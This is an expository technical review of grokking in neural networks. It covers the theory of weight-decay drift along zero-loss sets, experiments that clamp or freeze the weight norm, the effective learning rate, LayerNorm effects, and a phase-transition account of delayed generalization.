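At any point of the set, we can split the weight vector θ into a part tangent to the set, θ_tan, and a part perpendicular to it, θ_perp. In the slow phase only the tangent part of the decay moves the weights, so dθ/dt = −λ · θ_tan. Since V is the squared length of θ,

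dV/dt = 2θ · dθ/dt = −2λ · |θ_tan|²

V equals |θ_tan|² + |θ_perp|², so it never falls faster than the simple law's rate of 2λV, and it falls at that rate only if θ is entirely tangent to the set. The simple law therefore gives a lower bound on the time V needs to reach a given value. This may partly explain why Truong and colleagues measured a slower fall than decay alone would produce, though they used AdamW, which the theorem does not cover.

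The part of the decay perpendicular to the zero-loss set pushes the weights slightly off the set until the loss gradient is large enough to cancel it. The displacement is of order λ, so the training loss is of order λ², which looks like zero on a plot. But the gradient is of order λ, the same as the decay. A training loss close to zero therefore doesn't justify the simple law's assumption that the gradient is negligible.

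The scaling objection also disappears in this setting. If θ and cθ both fit the same non-zero targets, then c^L must equal 1, so two different points of the zero-loss set cannot be multiples of each other. Any fall in V within the set must therefore turn the weight vector. The same equation gives the rate of turning as λ · |θ_tan| · |θ_perp| / V, in radians per unit of time. This rate is greatest when θ_tan and θ_perp are equally long, and even then it is only λ/2, or about 29 degrees in a time of 1/λ. Slow decay therefore also delays generalization if the network must first turn its weights through a large angle.

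### A model with three weights

Musat extends the earlier two-weight example to three weights. The model predicts y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ and has one training example, 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The loss is zero on the plane w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 3. Musat trained the model from four starting points, and each time the weights first reached the plane and then moved straight to its point of lowest norm, (1, 1, 1). With these weights, the model performs ordinary addition.

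Suppose the model reaches the plane at (5, −1, −1), where V = 27. It fits the training example, but it multiplies the first number by five and subtracts the other two. The vector from the solution to this point is (4, −2, −2), with squared length 24, and it lies in the plane. For small λ, the drift gives

w(t) = (1, 1, 1) + (4, −2, −2) · e^(−λt)

V = 3 + 24 · e^(−2λt)

If the test inputs are independent standard normal numbers, the mean squared test error is the squared distance between the weights and (1, 1, 1), which is 24 · e^(−2λt).

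| Time since memorization | V | Test error | Angle between the weights and the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 24 | 71° |
| 1.1/λ | 5.67 | 2.67 | 43° |
| 2.3/λ | 3.24 | 0.24 | 16° |

With V_post as its end point, the simple law gives a delay of log(27/3)/(2λ), or 1.1/λ. By then the test error is still 11% of its initial value. It falls to 1% after 2.3/λ, about twice as long.

Knowing the right threshold norm would not help. When the error reaches 1%, V is 3.24, and putting this into the law as V* still gives 1.1/λ. The law fails because it treats V as if it were falling towards zero, whereas it levels off at 3. The quantity that really shrinks by a constant fraction is the squared distance to the solution, which in this model is V − V_post. The correct delay is therefore

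log((V_mem − V_post)/(V* − V_post)) / (2λ)

If success means only halving the test error, V* is 15, and the two formulas give 0.29/λ and 0.35/λ. So the simple law is fairly accurate when the network succeeds long before V levels off. The corrected formula is exact only because this zero-loss set is flat. On a curved set, the tangent directions change as the weights move, and V − V_post may not equal the squared distance to the solution.

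Scaling alone would not have produced the solution. Dividing (5, −1, −1) by 3 gives a weight vector with the same norm as (1, 1, 1), but it predicts 1 instead of 3 on the training example and still subtracts the second and third numbers.

### Tests on small networks

Musat independently proves a similar theorem for squared loss and also bounds the direction of the gradient. Near a smooth part of the zero-loss set, the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient and any tangent direction is at most a constant times the distance to the set. Since the gradient and the distance are both of order λ, the gradient moves the weights along the set at a speed of order λ² at most, while weight decay moves them at a speed of order λ. The gradient therefore keeps the network near the set but has almost no influence on where it goes within the set.

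Musat also proves that for almost every choice of target values, the zero-loss set has no singular points, meaning points where it isn't smooth. But this may not hold for modular addition, because "almost every" refers to targets chosen from a continuous range, and the targets in modular addition are exactly 1 for the right answer and 0 for all the others. A target of 0 can be an exception: if a model outputs the product w₁w₂, the zero-loss set is a smooth curve when the target is 1 but two crossing lines when the target is 0.

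To test the theory, Musat trained five two-layer networks with 128 hidden neurons on addition modulo 11. The networks were small because the method requires the derivative of every output with respect to every weight. At each step, Musat compared the actual movement of the weights with the estimated direction of steepest norm descent within the zero-loss set. The two were most similar while the test loss was falling. This supports the theory for the period when the networks begin to generalize, but the test set contained only 7 of the 66 pairs of numbers.

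A simulation gives stronger evidence. For addition modulo 37, Musat replaced ordinary training of a two-layer network with a procedure that kept the training loss at zero from the first step. The procedure always set the second layer to the smallest weights that fitted every training example exactly, and moved the first layer in the direction that most reduced the total squared norm of both layers. Test accuracy was no better than chance for the first 500 steps, then rose to 100% by about step 2,000. The first layer arranged the numbers on circles, as trained networks do.

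With the decay term written as λθ, these 500 and 2,000 steps correspond to times of about 0.5/λ and 2/λ. The procedure has no random noise after initialization, so the delay could not have been the time noise needed to carry the network over a barrier. Norm minimization on the zero-loss set is thus enough to produce delayed generalization on this task. However, the simulation assumes that the second layer adapts instantly to the first, which only approximates real training.

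Boursier and colleagues saw the same sequence in matrix completion. They generated a 20 × 20 table of rank 3, meaning three underlying patterns can produce all its entries, and trained on half of them with λ = 0.001. The model fitted this half by about t = 1, using many more patterns than necessary. By about t = 10,000, or 10/λ, all but three patterns had faded and the model had recovered the table. They also trained a ReLU network with 100 hidden neurons on ten points from a simple curve. It generalized after a similar slow fall in the norm, although the theorem doesn't cover it because ReLU has a kink.

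The theorems apply in the limit as λ goes to zero and do not establish how small λ must be in practice. Many of the experiments on modular addition use AdamW with λ = 1, and AdamW rescales the gradient, which changes the direction of each step. It is therefore plausible, but not proven, that the weights in those experiments follow the steepest descent of the norm.

### Why large weights turn late

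Boursier and colleagues show that the norm falls slowly, but their theorem doesn't explain why the weight vector should turn mostly at the end. Lyu and colleagues explain this for networks that start with very large weights. They take a smooth homogeneous network with starting weights αθ₀, where θ₀ is a fixed weight vector at which the network outputs zero for every input. They let the scale α go to infinity while λ goes to zero as some power of 1/α.

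For squared loss and any constant c between 0 and 1, they prove that the network's predictions at time (1 − c) · log α/λ converge to those of a kernel predictor. This predictor treats the outputs as linear in the weights near θ₀ and fits the data with the smallest change in weights. At some time between log α/λ and (1 + c) · log α/λ, the weights come close to a stationary point of a different problem, fitting the data with the smallest total norm.

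The direction must change because of homogeneity, the same property that gave rise to the objection. Before the transition, the weights are close to sθ₀, where s = α · e^(−λt). Changing their direction by a small vector δ changes the outputs by roughly s^L times a linear function of δ, so the size of δ needed to fit the data is proportional to 1/s^L. In a two-layer network, this is of order 1/10,000 when s = 100, and 1/100 when s = 10. When s is about 1, δ must be as large as θ₀ itself. The network can therefore fit its training data with an almost random direction while its weights are large, but has to find a new direction once they are small.

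This gives the threshold norm a meaning to which the objection does not apply. A network with a large norm can still represent the general rule, but the large norm lets training fit the data without finding that rule. This could plausibly explain why networks trained at a large fixed norm generalized badly in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

It also recovers the delay law. The squared norm falls from order α² to order 1, which at the full decay rate of 2λ takes a time of about log(α²)/(2λ) = (log α)/λ. The weights hardly turn during most of this fall, so θ is almost entirely tangent to the zero-loss set and V falls at nearly the full rate.

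Lyu and colleagues call the transition sharp because c can be as small as we like, which makes the transition's length negligible relative to log α/λ, though not necessarily short in absolute terms. In a two-layer network, the required change of direction takes a time of 2.3/λ to grow from 1% to order 1. For α = 100, the whole delay is only 4.6/λ, so this growth occupies half of it. The transition is sudden compared with the delay only if the starting scale is much larger.

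The theorem guarantees that the weights come close to a stationary point at some time in the window, but not that they stay there or that the point has the lowest possible norm. Boursier and colleagues emphasize that the weights might not stay, and their own result guarantees that they do under different assumptions.

Lyu and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on 40% of the addition table modulo 97, using plain gradient descent with learning rate η = 0.002 and weight decay λ = 0.0001. The network fitted the training set within about a million steps and generalized after about ten million, or roughly 2/(ηλ). Larger starting weights or weaker decay delayed generalization further.

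They also trained a model on 5% of the entries of a 97 × 97 multiplication table, with α = 10, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001. It fitted these entries in about ten steps, but the test loss fell sharply only after about a million steps. The formula log α/(ηλ) gives 230,000 steps, which is roughly the right order of magnitude, though a scale of 10 is far from the infinite scale that the theorem assumes.

The late solution is better than the early one only for some data. Lyu and colleagues built a classification task in which the early solution was correct, and the network's test accuracy first reached 100% and then fell to nearly 50%. They call this "misgrokking". The weights shrank and changed direction, as the theory requires, but the change moved the network away from the correct rule.

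### Cross-entropy and squared loss

Under squared loss, the outputs have to match the targets, so training must correct any uniform shrinkage of the weights. Under cross-entropy, the correct class only needs a higher score than the others, and increasing this difference, called the margin, always lowers the loss. A homogeneous network with large margins can therefore shrink all its weights for a while without changing their direction, and still classify every training example correctly with a very low loss. The scaling objection applies fully to this period, because the norm falls but test accuracy cannot change.

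There is also no exact zero-loss set to drift along, and neither the theorem of Boursier and colleagues nor Musat's covers this case.

Lyu and colleagues prove a classification theorem for two classes and the exponential loss, e^(−m) for an example with margin m, which behaves like cross-entropy when m is large. The transition again comes at about (log α)/λ, but the theorem describes the solutions only up to scale. Before the transition, the outputs grow without limit as α increases, while their ratios converge to those of the kernel classifier with the largest margin for its norm. Afterwards, the direction of the weights approaches a stationary point of the largest-margin problem for the full network.

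Finding the largest margin at a given norm is equivalent to finding the smallest norm that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Norm minimization therefore still applies to classification, with a minimum margin in place of exact targets. But a network can also improve its margins without weight decay, because the loss keeps falling as they grow, which helps explain why classification networks can grok without decay. In the addition experiment without decay, Lyu and colleagues found that the network still reached perfect test accuracy, but without the sharp transition.

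*Grokking as Structural Inference* derives a related effect for transformers. Attention determines which positions in the input the rest of the network can use. Under cross-entropy, the gradient that reaches the attention scores is at most a constant times the square root of the training loss, if the other weights stay bounded. Once the later layers have memorized the training set, attention therefore receives almost no gradient, even if it focuses on the wrong positions. Weight decay must first weaken the memorized solution enough for the loss to rise, which adds another waiting time proportional to 1/λ. The gradient is small during this wait, as the simple law requires, but the network generalizes only after the gradient grows again and redirects the attention.

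### Sudden change without a barrier

A smooth descent can look sudden because of how we measure success. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, study a linear model that learns to imitate another linear model from random inputs. They count a prediction as correct if its squared error is below a tolerance ε. With a single output, the accuracy then depends only on the mean squared error E:

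accuracy = erf(√(ε/(2E)))

Here erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1. Accuracy reaches 95% when E falls to ε/4. The training error reaches this point before the test error, and the time between the two is the grokking delay. Nothing special happens to the model at either moment, so Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in their setting is an artefact of how they define accuracy.

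The same formula applies to the model with three weights, whose test error is 24 · e^(−2λt). With ε = 0.001, test accuracy starts at 0.5%, stays below 10% until 3.0/λ, and passes 50% at 4.6/λ and 95% at 5.7/λ. Throughout, the error falls by the same fraction in each unit of time. The rise in accuracy takes almost as long as the plateau before it, but it looks like a step on the logarithmic time axis common in plots of grokking, where it covers less than a third of a power of ten.

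Levi and colleagues also find long delays without weight decay. When the number of training examples is only slightly larger than the input dimension, the training loss is nearly flat in some directions, and the model learns very slowly along them. The delay grows without bound as the two numbers approach each other. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports grokking in linear models and Gaussian processes, so a delay does not require a network that learns new internal features.

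However, a threshold in accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the test loss itself fell sharply in the multiplication table. Levi and colleagues also note that accuracy is not an exact function of the loss in more general models. The circles that form in networks trained on modular addition are a real change in how those networks compute their answers, whatever the accuracy curve looks like.

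Another possible cause is a saddle, a point that is stationary but has a downhill direction, like the top of a mountain pass. A path that arrives near a saddle slows down because the slope there is close to zero. Its deviation from the saddle then grows exponentially, so it remains too small to notice for a long time and becomes large quite quickly. A simple model for such a deviation x is

dx/dt = a · x(1 − x)

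A deviation that starts at x = 0.000001 takes 11.6/a to reach 10%, but only another 4.4/a to reach 90%. If the saddle is a saddle point of the norm within the zero-loss set, the growth rate a is proportional to λ. The saddle then lengthens the delay, but the delay remains proportional to 1/λ. The extra time depends on how close the path came to the saddle rather than on V.

Saddles do occur in these problems. In one of their matrix completion results, Lyu and colleagues add a small random perturbation to the starting weights because the path could otherwise get stuck at a saddle. None of these theorems establishes whether networks learning modular addition pass close to a saddle.

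A network at a saddle can leave without noise because a downhill path is already available, and a tiny initial deviation is enough to start it moving. If the deviation grows exponentially at rate a, making it a thousand times smaller at the start adds 6.9/a to the waiting time. Crossing a barrier requires noise, and the waiting time grows exponentially with the barrier's height.

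## Whether the norm is a cause or a by-product

In ordinary training with weight decay, the norm falls, the weight vector changes direction and test accuracy rises within the same few thousand steps. We therefore can't tell from such runs whether the fall in norm causes the network to generalize. Generalization could even come first and allow the norm to fall. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the account of Liu and colleagues with an argument by Varma and colleagues (2023) that the optimizer first finds an efficient solution that generalizes, and weight decay can then shrink the weights without harming accuracy.

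The nearly constant ratio V*/V_mem does not establish whether the falling norm causes grokking or only accompanies it. If V shrinks by a fixed fraction per step, it always reaches a fifth of V_mem after the same multiple of 1/(ηλ) steps. The ratio may therefore reflect only how long weight decay has been acting, regardless of what makes the network generalize at that time. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter has to change the norm directly and keep the rest of the training setup fixed.

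### Freezing the norm after memorization

Truong and colleagues did this in May 2026 using their one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97, with η = 0.001 and λ = 1. They intervened at T_mem, with three random seeds per condition. If a network did not grok, they followed it for 30,000 steps. The last column below shows the angle between the weight vectors at T_mem and late in training.

| Intervention at T_mem | V afterwards | Runs that grokked | Angle turned |
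|---|---|---|---|
| None | Falls | 3 of 3 | 75–80° |
| All weights multiplied by 0.9, once | Drops by 19%, then falls | 3 of 3 | 75–80° |
| Norm frozen | Stays at V_mem | 0 of 3 | 13.1° |
| Weight decay switched off | Grows | 0 of 3 | 10.4° |

The networks that grokked did so after about 2,000 to 4,000 steps, when their weights had turned by about 47°. The other six stayed near chance on the test set, and their weights turned by only about 12°. Truong and colleagues conclude that grokking requires the norm to fall and the weights to turn far enough.

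Freezing the norm meant multiplying all the weights by a common factor after every step, so that V returned to V_mem. This cancels weight decay almost completely, because decay also multiplies all the weights by a common factor. A step with decay, once rescaled, is the same as a rescaled step without decay at a learning rate about 0.1% higher. Decay therefore cannot change the direction of the weight vector, whether the norm is frozen or decay is switched off. The two interventions differ mainly in whether V can grow.

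Truong and colleagues also offer a theorem for the minimum angle α*. They treat the outputs as linear in the weights near T_mem and obtain, roughly,

sin α* = M / (G · √V_mem)

where M is the change in output needed to correct enough test examples, and G measures how strongly the outputs respond to the weights. With M ≈ 800, G ≈ 10 and √V_mem ≈ 109, this gives 47°. The full formula, however, subtracts twice the error of the linear approximation from M. They estimate that this error is at most 1,450, which is larger than M itself, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any minimum angle in this case. The 47° is better read as a measurement. In 36 further runs with various settings, tasks and architectures, the angle at the transition averaged 53°, with a standard deviation of 8°.

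The result of the single rescaling fits the delay law poorly. With the calibrated κ of 0.252, lowering V by 19% should have shortened the delay by about 420 steps. Instead, the median delay rose by 80 steps, with a 95% confidence interval from −353 to +419. The predicted change lies just outside this interval, although three seeds are too few for a firm conclusion. Truong and colleagues explain that a uniform rescaling leaves the direction of the weights unchanged, so training still has to change that direction.

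If so, the norm alone does not set the delay. In the six runs that grokked, the norm approached its final value with a time constant of about 1,200 steps, compared with about 4,800 for the direction of the weights. The direction therefore converged more slowly, although Truong and colleagues elsewhere describe the falling norm as the rate-limiting step.

The claim that weight decay is necessary also depends on the 30,000-step limit. When Power and colleagues trained a network on division without weight decay, it took close to a million steps to generalize. Three runs without decay that stop after 30,000 steps can't show that a network needs decay to grok.

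### Holding the norm at different values

In June 2026, Truong and colleagues, including three of the earlier study's four authors, replaced the all-or-nothing freeze with a range of fixed norms. They trained a two-layer feed-forward network on 40% of the addition table modulo 59, using full-batch AdamW with λ = 1. They measured the norm w as the square root of V, excluding biases.

In ordinary training, this network reached 90% test accuracy when w was about 54.6. The value stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the training fraction varied from 30% to 65%. In separate runs with λ = 3, a tenfold change in the learning rate changed the grokking time sevenfold but the norm at grokking by less than 1%. These results suggest that the network must reach a particular norm before it can generalize.

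To test this, they waited until the network had memorized the training data, then rescaled all the weights after every step to keep the norm w at a chosen value. For each seed, runs at different norms had the same initial weights, training data and history up to the intervention. The table gives the median T_grok, in steps, across 16 seeds.

| Held norm (multiple of usual value) | η = 0.001 | η = 0.002 | η = 0.004 | η = 0.008 |
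|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.4 (0.85) | 1,492 | 916 | 697 | 587 |
| 54.6 (1.00) | 4,077 | 2,891 | 1,961 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 (1.15) | 13,426 | 12,317 | 10,221 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 (1.30) | 27,925 | 23,168 | 19,501 | 16,893 |

Networks grokked at every held norm, so none of these norms prevents grokking. A few of the 16 networks had not grokked by the 30,000-step limit, but only at the highest norm and at two of the four learning rates. However, raising the held norm from 0.85 to 1.30 times the usual value made grokking 19 to 29 times slower, depending on the learning rate. An eightfold increase in the learning rate made grokking only 1.7 to 3.2 times faster.

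In a finer sweep over ten norms, T_grok grew approximately as e^(7.64ρ) up to ρ = 1.25, where ρ is the norm as a multiple of its usual value, as in the table. Each increase of 0.1 in ρ roughly doubled T_grok. Across four primes from 41 to 71, the coefficient of ρ was between 7.1 and 7.9. A one-layer attention model without normalization was more sensitive, with a coefficient of about 15. Its median T_grok rose from 718 steps at ρ = 0.85 to 73,966 at ρ = 1.15.

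The range of norms may be too narrow to justify calling the dependence exponential. The curve flattens at the top, and for p = 41 at ρ = 1.30, the network took 39,000 steps instead of the 100,000 that the exponential predicts. A power law, with T_grok proportional to about the seventh power of the norm, fits the four medians at η = 0.001 slightly better than an exponential. The data show that the dependence is steep but don't establish its exact form.

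At the bottom of the range, with ρ held at 0.85, networks trained on p = 31 memorized the training set but did not grok within the step limit. Truong and colleagues suggest that the norm was too small for the network to form the general solution efficiently.

### What the clamp implies for the drift account

The row at 1.00 is a serious problem for the simple delay law. These networks were already at their usual grokking norm soon after memorization, so their norm had no further to fall and the law predicts almost no delay. At η = 0.001, they still took about 4,000 steps, which Truong and colleagues describe as essentially as long as free training takes. In this setup, the fall of the norm doesn't seem to account for most of the delay.

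This row is also a control for the rescaling itself. If repeated rescaling slowed learning, it should have done so at 1.00 as well.

Changing the norm briefly had little effect on T_grok. When Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once, to between 0.70 and 1.30 times the usual value, and then let training continue, the median T_grok stayed within about 15% of the control. Shrinking only the embedding, hidden or output weights once by 20% changed T_grok by about 3% at most. After a single rescaling, AdamW soon brings the norm back to where its updates and the weight decay balance. By contrast, holding the norm between 0.90 and 1.15 changed T_grok by a factor of 7.3.

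These results suggest that weight decay may instead set the norm at which the network spends most of the plateau, and that this norm may determine how fast the network can reorganize. In free training, the norm at grokking was about 63 for λ = 0.3, 55 for λ = 1 and 49 for λ = 3. Putting 63 and 49 into the exponential relation gives a sevenfold difference in grokking time, not far from the tenfold difference that the delay law predicts for this range of λ. The calculation is crude because the norm varies during free training, but it shows that a delay roughly proportional to 1/λ need not be the time the norm takes to reach a threshold.

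Truong and colleagues argue that the delays seen when the norm is held high cannot be an ordinary effect of regularization, since no weight decay setting takes the network to those norms. Their measurements partly contradict this. The comparison runs used only λ between 1 and 8, but the run at λ = 0.3 grokked at a norm of about 63, the same as the clamp at 1.15. Weak decay may therefore delay grokking in much the same way as a clamp at a high norm.

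### Freezing as a long delay

The clamp results change the interpretation of the freezing experiment. At η = 0.001, none of the networks held at 1.30 times the usual norm grokked before step 20,000. An earlier version of the experiment stopped there, and Truong and colleagues had concluded that a high norm prevents grokking. Longer training showed that a high norm only delays grokking.

The freezing experiment held the norm much higher. V_mem was about five times V*, so the frozen networks had about 2.3 times the norm at which the controls' test accuracy rose. Their limit of 30,000 steps was only about ten times the controls' grokking time. In the clamp experiment, a norm just 30% above the usual value made grokking seven times slower. If that trend continues at all at higher norms, a frozen network would need far more than 30,000 steps to grok, so we should expect zero successes in six runs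 whether a high norm delays grokking or prevents it.

This reading is plausible but unproven. The clamp experiments did not go above 1.30, and Truong and colleagues leave open whether networks stop generalizing at much higher norms. The freezing experiment used a transformer with LayerNorm, while the clamped networks had no normalization, and normalization changes the norm's effect.

### Why a larger norm might slow generalization

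Truong and colleagues do not derive the steep dependence on the held norm. One candidate explanation is that cross-entropy gradients vanish when a network's outputs are large. If the correct answer beats every other answer by a margin m, the gradient for that example is of order e^(−m). The clamped network has three weight matrices in sequence, so its margins grow roughly as the cube of its norm. A network held at a large norm can then fit the training data with margins so large that the remaining gradient barely changes its weights.

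In a clamped run, only the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can change the direction of the weights, because the rescaling cancels the weight decay. This gradient can still lead to a solution that generalizes, because lowering the loss at a fixed norm tends to increase the smallest margins, which is closely related to minimizing the norm.

The simplest version of this explanation does not fit the measurements. If the typical margin is 10, a 10% larger norm raises it by about 3.3, which makes the gradient about 27 times smaller, yet the grokking time only doubled. This version also predicts that the logarithm of the grokking time rises more and more steeply with the norm, but the measured curve flattens.

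AdamW rescales the gradients, so if all of them become 27 times smaller, the step eventually returns to its previous size. A small constant in the rescaling formula, 10⁻⁸ in these experiments, prevents this only when the gradients are tiny. Vanishing gradients would therefore explain the delay more directly under plain gradient descent than under AdamW.

The direction of the gradient may matter more than its size. Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that after memorization the gradient points largely along the existing weights. Steps in this direction make the outputs larger without changing the predictions. The clamp removes this part of each step and leaves only the part that changes the direction of the weights. If that remaining part is a smaller share of the gradient when the norm is large, a high norm would slow grokking even under AdamW. The clamp results include no measurement of this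 share, so the idea remains untested there.

### The effective learning rate

A smaller norm can also speed up learning because the same update turns a short weight vector through a larger angle than a long one. The effective learning rate measures this relative step size. Lyle and colleagues define it for networks whose outputs do not change when all the weights are multiplied by a constant c. Under plain gradient descent, it is η/|θ|², because multiplying the weights by c makes the weight vector c times longer and the gradient c times smaller. Under Adam, which largely removes the effect of the gradient's size, it is η/|θ|.

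Lyle and colleagues argue that weight decay helps networks grok by raising the effective learning rate. On this reading, a low norm helps because it lets the network replace the features it used for memorization, not because it has any special connection with general solutions. A higher learning rate should have the same effect.

In one experiment, one-block transformers without LayerNorm were trained for a million steps on 20% of the addition table modulo 117, with different learning rates and amounts of weight decay. In one version the norm could change freely, and in the other the weights were periodically returned to their initial norm. The fixed-norm networks generalized quickly and consistently across seeds. The free-norm networks needed strong weight decay to do the same, and the learning rate affected them more than the decay did.

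In a further experiment, raising the learning rate triggered grokking at a chosen time. The networks had first trained at constant norm with a learning rate too low for grokking, in some cases for several hundred thousand steps. Raising the rate to 0.01 substantially changed the hidden neurons' activity patterns, and the networks generalized. Raising it only to 0.001 had neither effect. These runs included LayerNorm, with weight decay on its scale parameters, but the norm of the weight matrices stayed constant throughout, so a fall in that norm cannot have caused the transition.

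The comparison between fixed and free norms is less decisive. Returning the weights to their initial norm prevents the growth that usually accompanies memorization. This keeps the effective learning rate high, but it also keeps the outputs small, so either effect could have helped.

The clamp experiment separates the two effects because it varies the norm and the learning rate independently. Networks held at a norm of 71.0 with η = 0.008 had an effective learning rate about five times higher than those held at 46.4 with η = 0.001, but took 11 times as long to grok. In this network, then, the effective learning rate cannot be the main reason a larger norm lengthens the delay.

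The freezing experiment supports the same conclusion. Weights in the frozen networks turned, on average, at least 25 times more slowly than those in the controls did before grokking. The controls' norm had fallen by a factor of only about 2.3 by then, which would raise the effective learning rate under Adam by the same factor. Most of the difference in turning speed must therefore have come from updates that were smaller or less consistent in direction in the frozen networks.

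### LayerNorm

LayerNorm rescales a layer's activity to a standard size before passing it on, so doubling the weights that feed into it leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Most weights in a transformer with LayerNorm come before such a step, and the total weight norm is therefore a poor measure of the size of the outputs. The main exception is the unembedding, the last weight matrix, which turns the final activity into a score for each answer.

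Truong and colleagues found a matching difference in the norms of a one-layer transformer with LayerNorm. The total norm at grokking varied by 15–17% across training fractions, but the unembedding norm varied by only 3–5%. The clamp also had a weaker effect than in the version without LayerNorm. Holding the unembedding above its usual norm delayed grokking by at most a factor of about two, and holding an earlier group of weights had a similar effect.

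The one-layer transformer in the May experiments had LayerNorm, so for most of its weights, the norm could affect learning only through the effective learning rate. The delay law's successful predictions for that network are therefore weak evidence that the total norm controls generalization.

When Lyle and colleagues added LayerNorm to their transformer and again kept the weights at their initial norm, it completely failed to generalize, although fixing the total norm might seem to do little harm in a network with LayerNorm. They attribute the failure to LayerNorm making the inputs to the attention layer larger, which concentrated attention on few positions and made it difficult to adjust. A network can correct this by shrinking the relevant weight matrices only if its norm is free to change. Applying weight decay to LayerNorm's scale parameters, which set the size of its output, restored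 grokking.

The same problem may have affected the freezing experiment, which also combined LayerNorm with a fixed total norm. Its frozen networks may have failed because their attention could not adjust, rather than because they needed exponentially more time. Measuring the attention patterns in the frozen runs could help decide between these explanations.

### Grokking with a rising norm

According to the summary by Truong and colleagues, Golechha reported in 2024 that networks trained on handwritten digits and film reviews grokked outside the expected range of weight norms, even without weight decay and while the norm was increasing. Golechha concluded that the norm is correlated with grokking but does not cause it.

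This evidence shows that grokking doesn't always require a falling norm. The norm may still affect the delay, because a network whose norm rises may generalize later than it would have at a lower norm. The clamped networks also grokked without any fall in the norm, but they took much longer when it was high.

In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) trained a feed-forward network on 40% of the addition table modulo 97, replacing weight decay with other penalties. One was the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which favours solutions with many zero weights. Another was the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which favours matrices that combine only a few patterns. Both produced grokking, and the delay grew as the product of learning rate and penalty strength fell. With the ℓ1 penalty, the network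 generalized even though V increased.

They also prove a general version of the 1/(ηλ) scaling. Under certain conditions on the training loss near the starting point, and with a small penalty of strength β on some quantity, gradient descent first fits the data. It then takes on the order of 1/(ηβ) steps to bring that quantity close to its lowest value among the solutions that fit. If solutions where that quantity is low generalize, the network groks. Slow drift therefore still occurs, but V is only one of the quantities that can drift.

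In some problems, lowering the weight norm does not lead to the correct solution. Notsawo and colleagues trained a linear model to recover 100 unknown numbers, only five of which were non-zero, from 30 measurements. With an ℓ1 penalty, the model fitted the measurements early and recovered the numbers much later. With weight decay and large initial weights, the test error dropped abruptly after a delay but never came close to zero. The ℓ2 norm had fallen as the drift account describes, but the solution with the lowest ℓ2 norm spreads the signal over many of the 100 numbers instead of five. In deeper linear models, gradient descent found the sparse solution without any explicit penalty.

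### Different delays at the same norm

Which connections a network has can change the grokking delay even when the norm is the same. In a 2023 study cited by Truong and colleagues, Minegishi and colleagues found that a sparse subnetwork selected from a larger network, called a "grokking ticket", generalized faster than a dense network with a matching norm. If the norm alone determined the delay, the two networks should have generalized at about the same time.

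Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, tested this by intervening on a network's internal activity. Spectral entropy measures how evenly the variation in the last hidden layer is spread over different directions. It is 1 when the variation is equal in all directions and 0 when it lies along only one. In ten runs, spectral entropy fell below about 0.61 an average of 1,020 steps before the network grokked.

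An intervention that prevented this fall by mixing the internal representations delayed grokking by 5,020 steps. A second version also rescaled the weights so that their norm followed its usual course. The delay rose to 8,304 steps in that version, and 28 of 30 networks grokked.

A network whose norm changes as usual can therefore still generalize late. Truong and colleagues conclude that the fall in entropy, not the norm, is the primary cause. This does not follow, because mixing the representations directly disrupts the structure the network has to build. A sufficiently disruptive intervention would delay grokking under any account, including one in which the norm normally determines the timing. Low entropy isn't sufficient for grokking either, since Truong and colleagues also saw it in feed-forward networks that did not grok.

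Kumar and colleagues' 2024 explanation can accommodate most of these findings. They describe grokking as a change from "lazy" training, in which a network fits its data while its internal features hardly change, to training in which it learns new features. Large weights favour lazy training because, as in the theorem of Lyu and colleagues, a small change of direction is enough to fit the data. On this view, the norm is therefore one of several causes. Lyle and colleagues note that in very wide networks the regime at the start of training depends on the initial norm, the learning rate and the factors that scale each layer's outputs.

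### When the norm controls the delay

The weight norm has its clearest effect when it determines the size of the network's outputs, as it does in the feed-forward and attention models without LayerNorm. With LayerNorm, the relevant norm may be that of the unembedding or the attention weights, and the norm of the remaining weights affects training mainly by changing the effective learning rate.

The difference in norm also has to last. An experimenter can maintain it with a clamp, or weight decay can do so by changing the balance between shrinkage and the optimizer's updates. Under AdamW, the difference produced by a single rescaling does not last long enough to have much effect.

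The task also matters. Truong and colleagues repeated the clamp experiment on a version of sparse parity that the network does grok. At fixed weight decay, a fourfold change in the learning rate changed the norm at grokking by only about 3%, as in modular addition. But this norm shifted with the amount of training data, and clamping the norm at a different value gave about the same delay as using a weight decay that led to that value. They suggest that parity has general solutions at many norms, while modular addition has them at nearly a single norm. They have not tested this, and the run at λ = 0.3 suggests that the two tasks differ less than they claim.

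Even where these conditions hold, the norm controls the delay only if the other influences stay fixed. A higher learning rate, more training data or a better choice of connections can shorten the delay at the same norm. Weight decay also helps only if low-norm solutions are the ones that generalize, which is not true in the problem with five non-zero numbers. A single research group produced all the direct evidence for a large effect of the norm, using two small networks without normalization, both trained on modular addition with AdamW.

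## What the first-order account claims

The first-order account compares networks in equilibrium at different amounts of data, noise or weight decay, whereas the drift account follows a single network through training.

### A free-energy curve with two minima

Suppose many copies of a network train with random noise until their statistics stop changing. In each copy we measure an order parameter m. The free energy F(m) describes how often each value occurs:

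P(m) ∝ e^(−F(m)/T)

Here P(m) is the probability of m and T is the strength of the noise. A value of m has a low free energy, and so occurs often, if the weight settings that produce it have a low loss or if there are very many of them. As T approaches zero, only the loss matters.

Near a first-order transition, F has two minima with a barrier between them. As the control parameter changes, one minimum rises relative to the other until they are equally deep at the transition. Past the transition, the second minimum is deeper, so the most likely value of m jumps even though neither minimum has moved far. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), which uses this picture to explain how transformers learn to copy, notes that the original minimum can stay locally stable throughout. The order parameter may therefore jump without warning.

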